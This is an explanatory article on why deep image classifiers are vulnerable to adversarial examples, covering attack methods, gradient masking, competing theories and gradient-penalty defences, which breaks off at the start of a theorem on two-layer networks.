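# Why deep neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and whether hiding the gradient protects them

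## Adversarial examples, input gradients and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the model is a neural network, and a person can't see the difference between the altered picture and the original. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers, but most of the theory and proposed defences concern image classification. Researchers still disagree about why a network that labels ordinary photographs correctly fails on near-copies of them. Many defences make adversarial examples hard to compute, so the examples may still exist even when the defenders' own attack fails to find them.

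### Classifiers, losses and two kinds of gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network returns the class with the highest score. A further formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

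The loss measures how wrong an answer is. Image classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 90 per cent gives a loss of about 0.1, and 5 per cent gives about 3.

Training a network means lowering its loss on a large set of labelled examples. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) describes the usual procedure, backpropagation, in which the computer applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Together, these derivatives form the gradient of the weights. The training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with other examples.

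An attacker changes the image to raise the loss while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training keeps the images fixed and moves the weights down their gradient. The attacker uses the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 input numbers. The same chain rule gives this gradient when carried back one step further. If its entry for one colour value is 5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.05. If the entry is −5, lowering the value by 0.01 has the same effect. The attack moves the image up this gradient.

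### How researchers found the phenomenon

People were fooling learned classifiers well before anyone tried it on deep networks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the first adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Many then hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to confirm this in 2013, when they attacked their own non-linear detector of malicious PDF files as aggressively as they could and got only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files past it. They attributed this to the detector's complicated transformation of the input, which they thought was hard to invert.

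An attacker can use the gradient without inverting it. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues computed the direction in which a classifier's "malicious" score falls fastest, took a small step that way, and repeated this within a limit on the total change. A handwritten 3 changed this way was classified as a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. Five to ten changes to a PDF file were almost always enough to evade a detector built on a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier.

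Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same vulnerability in deep networks by accident in 2013. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to see what a network had learned by searching for the smallest change to an image that would change the network's label for it. They expected visible changes to the object or the background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) highlights another result of that work, that networks with different architectures or different training images often misclassify the same altered image.

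### The perturbation budget and robust accuracy

To make "slightly" exact, researchers choose a measure of distance and a number ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count an altered input as a valid adversarial example if its distance from the original is at most ε and the model misclassifies it. Two distances dominate the literature. If δ is the list of changes to the input numbers, they are

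$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The l-infinity norm, on the left, is the largest change to any single number. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The usual l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker can change all 3,072 colour values in an image at once, each by up to 8 on the original scale, or about 3 per cent of the full range. A value of 100 could end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

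The l2 norm, on the right, limits the combined size of the changes. Under an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could shift one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74. Accuracies under the two norms therefore measure robustness to different sets of perturbations, and Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack breaks a defence only if it keeps to the norm and budget the defenders named.

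Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Someone who disguises malware needs the program to still run, but has no reason to keep the file close to the original. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend their use, arguing that a model that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail under a looser, more realistic one.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Ideally one would know the share that stays correct under every permitted change:

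$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\big],$$

where x is a test image, y its correct label and f(x) the model's answer. Nobody can compute this by trying everything. Even if each colour value could take only the 17 whole steps from −8 to +8, one CIFAR-10 image would have a number of permitted variants that runs to 3,780 digits. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, which a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing.

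Evaluators therefore run an attack, which is a directed search for one bad perturbation. A successful search shows that the image is not robust, but a failed one doesn't show that it is, because a better search might succeed. So if a defence's measured robust accuracy is 60 per cent, its true robust accuracy is 60 per cent or less. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define "obscurity" as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack reaches. One of the defences they re-tested uses a trained denoising network to clean each picture before classifying it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, it had 75 per cent accuracy under the kind of attack its inventors had used and 0 per cent under a stronger one. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound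 on robust accuracy, and Trusov and colleagues note that defences with such proofs are less accurate on ordinary images, need a lot of computation and cover only small perturbations.

### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it from the assumption that a network is nearly linear close to the input:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

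Here L is the loss, θ is the weights, and ∇ₓL is the input gradient. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero, so each colour value with a nonzero entry moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Its rule is

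$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any value that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget, and evaluators often repeat it from several such points. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for instance, used 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each and three random starts, and kept the worst result for each image.

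How close PGD comes to the true worst case has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. However, the evidence for the conjecture comes from networks trained normally or against PGD, and does not cover defences that tamper with the gradient.

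Four other kinds of attack recur in the literature:

- The Carlini-Wagner attack, which its inventors presented for three distance measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), uses gradient descent to find a small perturbation that lifts the score of a wrong class above the score of the right one.
- AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, is a fixed set of complementary attacks, with and without gradients, that an evaluator can run without tuning anything.
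- A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one model, typically the attacker's own, and applies it to another.
- A query attack works from the target's answers alone: the attacker submits many slightly different inputs and infers from the changes in the output which way to move.

### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli classify attackers by their knowledge of four things: the training data, how the system represents its inputs, the learning algorithm, and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the representation and the type of algorithm but not the data or the weights, so they collect similar data, train a substitute model and attack that. In experiments with PDF files by Biggio and colleagues, attackers who trained substitutes on only 100 files, with labels obtained from the target, evaded the target almost as often as attackers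 with full knowledge.

A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows something about the model, since anyone who queries an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels and that its makers trained it on pictures of animals. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of failed defences, objects that papers use the same label for different kinds of attacker. It recommends that every threat model give the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to send queries. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attackers' knowledge, adds code, training settings and computing resources to the list.

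Cryptographers design a cipher on the assumption that the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle that dates from 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to classifiers. A defence may rely on a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it with queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each classification meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

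Defences therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Existing attacks have settings that suited earlier targets, and they may fail against a new defence for reasons that have little to do with its robustness. Šrndić and Laskov's figure of 0.025 per cent is an example, because Biggio and Roli judged the attack behind it suitable for evading linear classifiers but too simple for the non-linear classifier it targeted.

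Few real attackers have the weights of the system they want to fool, so a defence that works only against outsiders can still be useful. Uesato and colleagues list the denoising defence that they reduced to 0 per cent among the real advances against attackers without access to the model. But such a defence offers less than robustness against a white-box attacker, which also covers weaker attackers. Adversarial examples may still exist, and the protection lasts only until an outsider builds a good enough substitute for the model.

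### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients do not help find them. A model that takes a single number as input is enough to illustrate this.

Suppose the input is a single brightness value, x = 0.500, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.469 to 0.531. Suppose also that the loss is 0.1 for every value below 0.52 and 3.0 from 0.52 upwards. At x the model gives the right class a probability of 90 per cent. At 0.53, which is within the budget, it gives 5 per cent and misclassifies the input. But the loss is flat around x, so the gradient and its sign are both 0, and FGSM returns the input unchanged. PGD started at x never moves either. An evaluator who ran only these two attacks would wrongly record the input as robust.

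An attacker can easily find the error without the gradient by checking the loss at both ends of the permitted range, because the loss at the upper end is 3.0. A random start also lands beyond 0.52 about 18 per cent of the time, but it succeeds this often only because the example has one dimension. If an adversarial example required 20 colour values to lie in the top 18 per cent of their ranges at once, a random start would find it about once in 700 trillion attempts.

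A second model's loss rises steadily through the same point with a slope of 2. Its gradient is larger than the first model's, and FGSM moves the input to 0.531. The loss there is only 0.16 and the right class still has a probability of 85 per cent, so this model is robust at x, unlike the flat model.

A small gradient at the input, then, is a different property from a small change of loss over the whole permitted region, and robustness depends on the second. For a loss without jumps and an l-infinity budget the connection is

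$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\ \le\ \varepsilon\cdot\max_{z}\|\nabla_x L(z)\|_1,$$

where z ranges over every point within the budget and the norm on the right adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The bound needs the gradient to be small everywhere in the region. Its value at x alone guarantees nothing. Shrinking the gradient need not even stop the attack, since FGSM and PGD use only the signs: a gradient divided by a million leads to the same perturbation, unless the computer rounds it to zero.

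The earliest gradient attacks ran into flat regions of this kind. Biggio and colleagues found neural networks much harder to evade than support vector machines. They attributed the difference to areas where the networks' output hardly changed, which stopped the gradient descent after a few steps for most malicious files. They then added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files. This gave the attack a direction to follow across the flat areas, and it evaded the networks far more often.

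A masked gradient can also be large and misleading. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and attacked each with a budget of 8/255. Some networks underwent adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples recomputed against the current model at each step. Training is unstable when FGSM produces those examples, and two runs of the same recipe gave very different results.

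| Training (Gomes) | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM, stable run | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM, failed run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Penalty on the scores' derivatives | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The failed run has by far the highest accuracy in the table under FGSM, but its accuracy falls to zero under PGD. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for networks with masked gradients and found that it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again. FGSM's single full-length step goes past the peak to a point where the loss is low.

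The last row is direct evidence on whether damping gradients helps. During training, Gomes penalised the derivatives of the network's scores with respect to the input, measured at the training images. This gave some robustness, with 10 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack compared with zero after ordinary training, presumably because gradients that are small at an image often stay small some way around it. Training against PGD, which searches the whole region around each image for the worst point it can find, gave 27.5 per cent under AutoAttack, with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

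## The linear explanation of adversarial examples

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they have a great many inputs and respond to them almost linearly. The first explanations had instead blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. On that view, the space of images is full of tiny pockets where a network gives a wrong answer, and every ordinary image lies near one. The linear explanation starts with a classifier that has no hidden layers.

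### How small changes add up

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. The sum, w·x, is the score, and its sign decides the class. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the score changes by w·δ. Under an l-infinity budget no entry of δ can exceed ε in size, so input number i can shift the score by at most ε|wᵢ|. To raise the score by that much, the attacker gives δᵢ the same sign as wᵢ; the opposite sign lowers it. Doing this for all n inputs gives

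$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n,$$

where m is the average absolute weight. No single change exceeds ε however many inputs there are, but the total grows with n as long as m stays the same.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight is 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 8/255. The aligned perturbation then shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. If the classifier turns a score s into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1+e⁻ˢ), it gives an image with a score of 2.4 a 92 per cent probability of being in the positive class. The attack lowers the score to −2.4 and the probability to 8 per cent.

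If a coin toss instead decides whether each number goes up or down by 8/255, some changes raise the score, others lower it, and most of the effect cancels. The typical shift is √3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.09. Both perturbations change every colour value by the same amount, but the aligned one shifts the score about 55 (√3,072) times as much. A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail against an attacker.

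To extend this to a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replace the loss near the image with its linear approximation:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x).$$

The gradient now takes the place of the weights. The best perturbation is ε times the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the gradient's l1 norm, ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. FGSM finds the worst permitted perturbation exactly for logistic regression, the two-class model above, but for a deep network it does so only if the loss is close to linear across all permitted perturbations.

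### The panda and the digits

The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values. A single FGSM step of that size changed the network's label, but the picture looked the same.

They measured error rates on smaller models, mostly using MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The softmax classifier in the table computes one linear score per digit. Each hidden unit in a maxout network returns the largest of several linear functions.

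| Model and data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s and 7s from MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of only 1.6 per cent on unaltered digits. But an ε of 0.25 is eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by arguing that an MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily.

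Training on random noise gave little protection, as the calculation suggests. A maxout network trained on digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM examples. Averaging several networks also helped little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks with different random seeds misclassified 91.1 per cent of the examples when the attack targeted all twelve, and 87.9 per cent when it targeted only one. So the errors are not specific to individual networks, and a vote would not remove them.

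### Are deep networks linear enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers deliberately choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, but engineers tune them to work mostly in the straighter middle of their range. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores, the curves consisted of straight segments. The wrong label also persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

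The linear explanation may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If any step with a large enough component along the gradient can fool a network, two networks with similar gradients will share many errors. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. They made adversarial examples on a maxout network and tested them on two shallow models. When the maxout network and a shallow model both erred, the linear softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response falls off with distance from a central point, did so only 54.3 per cent of the time. RBF networks also had an average confidence of only 1.2 per cent in their mistakes, compared with 60.6 per cent on clean digits, but they generalise poorly.

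The linear approximation has limits at the usual perturbation budgets. Against Gomes's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD was a stronger attack than FGSM, which could not happen if the loss were linear over the whole 8/255 budget. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a result on ImageNet in which FGSM's error rate stayed between about 63 and 69 per cent while ε rose from 2 to 32. If the loss were linear, it would have risen sixteen times as much at ε = 32 as at ε = 2. The gradient at the image therefore gives a good direction for a short step but predicts the loss poorly further away.

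### Image size and the size of the gradient

The product εmn grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the average weight stays the same. In practice the average weight shrinks as inputs are added, as *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out. Before training, engineers give each unit random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. The typical weight therefore falls as 1/√n, and the aligned shift grows as n/√n, or √n. If the image in the worked example grows to 64 by 64 pixels, n rises fourfold to 12,288, the weights halve to 0.025, and the aligned shift doubles to 9.6, while the typical effect of random noise stays at 0.09.

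Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same rule holds for deep networks made of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. Their proof assumes that:

- each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights;
- the weights have mean zero and the usual starting variance, with no correlation within a unit and no dependence between layers;
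- every input number reaches the output through the same pattern of layer sizes, which convolutional networks satisfy except near the edges of the image.

The theorem applies to untrained networks, because training breaks its assumptions about the weights. Only experiments can show whether its conclusion also holds for trained networks. The proof also does not cover residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

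They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of weights on each size. Copying adds no information, so any extra vulnerability must come from the classifier. After training, the average l1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √n. Vulnerability to PGD rose with it, but accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on image size. Training on PGD examples reduced the growth, and almost eliminated it when strong enough to start reducing accuracy. The attack budget was only 0.08 per cent of the pixel range, about a fortieth of 8/255, and a linear approximation is most accurate over such short distances.

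They also found that the gradients shrank on the training images during training, but grew on the test images. A network may revert towards its initial gradients away from the points it has learned. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, likewise find that attacks are easier in higher dimensions, but leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

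### An objection: the score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the argument from dimension. An attack succeeds when the shift is large enough relative to the score it has to overturn, and that score, w·x, also grows in proportion to n if weights and pixels keep the same distributions. They trained a linear support vector machine to separate 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Fooling them on 99 per cent of the test digits took a perturbation with an l2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels barely reduced the change needed in each one.

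This seems to contradict Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who also enlarged images without adding information. The weights probably explain the difference. Tanay and Griffin's classifier learned smooth weights that look like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, so the contributions of neighbouring pixels to the score add up for the image as well as for the perturbation. Random starting weights have no such pattern, so the image's contributions mostly cancel, while the attacker's add up because each is matched to the sign of its weight. If this is right, extra inputs help the attacker when the weights look like noise compared with the images. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the input gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise, whereas those of robust classifiers concentrate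 on the edges in the picture.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes. Linearity is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, even with 10,000 inputs.

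### Tilted boundaries

Their alternative explanation concerns where the boundary between the classes lies. Natural images occupy only a thin, roughly surface-like region, often called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary that separates the images correctly on this surface also extends beyond it, where the training images hardly constrain its angle.

The effect appears even in two dimensions. Suppose one class sits at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). The score x₁ separates them, and each point is a distance of 1 from the boundary. The score x₁ + 20x₂ gives the same labels, because x₂ is always 0 in the data. But its boundary is almost parallel to the line through the two points, so each point is only about 0.05 away from it. An attacker can change the label by moving x₂ by slightly more than 0.05.

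Real data vary a little in every direction that matters to a classifier, and Tanay and Griffin calculated how much tilting the boundary would alter the labels of such data. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 along one direction and one millionth along the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2 per cent of the labels, which would barely affect test accuracy.

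They attribute the tilt to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidental features of its training images. In one experiment they replaced 5 per cent of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. With a penalty on large weights, the support vector machine's weight vector deviated by about 3 degrees from the line joining the average images of the two classes. Without the penalty it deviated by about 87 degrees, as the boundary tilted to fit the noise images, and the adversarial perturbations became fine-grained and barely perceptible, like those for GoogLeNet. On the real 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the deviation from about 4 to 83 degrees, and test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty.

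A penalty on weights helped only when the classifier worked directly on pixels. When the inputs were first rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, the classifier got only 1.5 per cent of test digits wrong, yet perturbations of length about 10⁻¹⁸ fooled it.

For deep networks, overfitting by tilting remains a hypothesis. Tanay's later essay, *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, concedes that the simple picture does not apply to them, because their boundaries are too convoluted to show in a single plane. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. The overfitting half of the account also has difficulty explaining transfer. As Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued, networks that fit chance features of different training sets have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes.

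### Gradient leaking

In 2020, Li, Cheng and colleagues tested a similar idea on deep networks in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*. The input gradient at any image can be split into a part along the data manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The network needs the part along the manifold to tell the classes apart. The perpendicular part has no effect on images that lie exactly on the manifold, so neither training loss nor test accuracy constrains it, but an attacker can use it. The paper's "gradient leaking" hypothesis is that the perpendicular part is much larger than the other in ordinarily trained networks.

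Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural images, so Li and colleagues approximated it with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the images vary along them. On CIFAR-10, the first 300 of the 3,072 directions contain 96.85 per cent of the variation between images. For each gradient g they computed

$$\alpha_d=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(g\cdot v_i)^2}{\|g\|_2^2},$$

the share of its squared length that falls within the first d directions v₁ to v_d. With d = 300, the average share was 4.0 per cent for one network and 5.6 per cent for another. A direction drawn at random would have a share of 300/3,072, or 9.8 per cent, so these gradients avoided the main directions of the data even more than chance would. The smallest successful perturbations had almost the same distribution over the directions as the gradients.

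The share was highest after the first pass through the training images and then declined. Li and colleagues infer that networks first learn large-scale patterns and later add small-scale ones, such as textures, which improve accuracy but also make the network fragile. This differs from Tanay and Griffin's explanation, since patterns that help on test images are not just accidents of the training set. Li and colleagues' defence provides some evidence that these patterns are useful. Projecting the training images onto the 300 main directions raised one network's error on ordinary test images from 5.9 to 11.7 per cent, as expected if the discarded directions carried real information. Part of that increase may come from the mismatch between projected training images and unprojected test images.

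They then asked whether the gradient's direction predicts robustness better than its length. Across eight ImageNet models, the square root of α₄₀₀ accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the average perturbation needed to fool a model, and the reciprocal of the gradient's length accounted for 90 per cent. That difference is small for a sample of eight models, two of which were far more robust than most of the rest. The 94 per cent also depends on the number of directions used, and drops to 32 per cent with 6,351 directions instead of 400.

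Results from the defence show that aligning the gradient with the manifold is not enough, because the gradient can still be steep enough for a small step to cross into another class. The strongest version, which also adds noise along ten of the minor directions during training, put 94 per cent of one network's gradient into the main 300 directions and raised the average perturbation needed to fool it from 0.090 to 0.308 in l2 length. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, put only 42 per cent there but raised the perturbation to 0.664, and its gradients were less than a sixth as long.

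### Penalising the gradient

If large gradients cause the vulnerability, training a network to have small ones should reduce it. The simplest method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|,$$

where λ sets its strength. The idea dates from the early 1990s, when Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun used a squared version to help networks generalise. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried it as a defence on images of digits and letters. Their networks resisted FGSM examples computed on other models, but still seemed vulnerable to examples computed on themselves.

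Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed why such a penalty resembles adversarial training. For a small perturbation budget ε, FGSM raises the loss by ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images is equivalent to adding half that amount to the loss. The linear account works very well on CIFAR-10 when attacks are limited to 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, where networks trained with penalties had nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples.

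Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the penalty at a larger budget, on ImageNet, with a type of network called a Swin transformer. They penalised the l1 norm of the gradient at unaltered images only. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
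| Adversarial, with PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty achieves over 90 per cent of the robustness of adversarial training with about 60 per cent of the computation. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this result, because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. The gap between the two methods widens from 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points as the budget grows, which is consistent with the penalty controlling the loss only to first order. But the adversarially trained model was trained only at 4/255, and might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255 if it had been trained at those budgets.

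The penalty's effect depended on the activation function. In a smaller network with smooth activations, it worked about as well as adversarial training. With ReLUs, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, it sharply reduced accuracy on clean images and barely improved robustness.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, give a condition that shows what a small gradient leaves out. Let ℓ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that the classifier errs when ℓ rises above 0. Let ω(ε) be the most by which ℓ can exceed its linear approximation within the budget. An image is then safe from l-infinity attacks if

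$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1+\omega(\varepsilon)\ <\ -\ell(x).$$

Suppose the right class leads by 2, the gradient's l1 norm is 20 and the budget is 8/255. The linear term is then 0.63, and the image is safe if ω is below 1.37. Training might cut the norm to 2 and the linear term to 0.06, but if ω is 2.5, the condition still fails and an adversarial example may exist. Dividing all the scores by ten shrinks the gradient tenfold, but it shrinks the lead by the same factor, so the same perturbations still fool the classifier.

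Finlay and Oberman estimated the gradient's length by comparing the loss at the image with the loss a short step away. They report results competitive with adversarial training, even for ReLU networks. Penalizing the change in loss over that step also discourages some of the curvature that a derivative at one point misses, which may be why they succeeded with ReLUs where Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues failed. However, ω has to be estimated by sampling for a large network, so their condition can only estimate robustness, not prove it.

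### What linearity leaves unexplained

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a hidden layer can, with enough units, represent a function that is flat around every training image and still assigns different labels to different images. A linear classifier can't represent such a function. With the Swin transformers, the same architecture lost all its accuracy at 4/255 after ordinary training but kept more than half after training with a penalty, which confirms that training matters. Nearly linear components therefore make the vulnerability easy to produce and exploit, but not inevitable.

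The linear account explains what an attacker can do with a given set of weights, but not much about why training produces those weights. Nobody could have predicted from it that photographs would be vulnerable to attack and the half-black and half-white images would not. Three possible reasons why training produces vulnerable weights are overfitting, useful small-scale patterns, and the bias of gradient descent towards some of the many solutions that fit the training data.

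## Two-layer networks trained by gradient descent

A large network can usually label its training data correctly with many different sets of weights, some robust and some fragile. Gradient descent tends to find one kind of solution, even if the loss has no term that favours it. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias, and have mostly studied it to explain why large networks do well on new data. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that for certain small networks the same bias leads to adversarial examples, even though robust weights exist.

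### Fragility before training

Networks can be vulnerable before training starts, because random weights make an input's contributions to the score mostly cancel. For a single linear unit with random weights w and an input of d numbers that are each about 1 in size, the input's length is about √d, but the score is only about ‖w‖. A step of length 1 directly against w is typically enough to change the score's sign, however large d is.

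Daniely and Shacham showed in 2020 that random ReLU networks also have small adversarial perturbations if each layer is much narrower than the one before. Vardi and colleagues describe two extensions of this result from 2021. Bubeck and colleagues covered general two-layer networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, and Bartlett and colleagues covered a large family of deeper networks. Like the theorem of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, these results apply only to untrained networks.

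### The theorem

Vardi and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer,

$$N(x)=\sum_{j}v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

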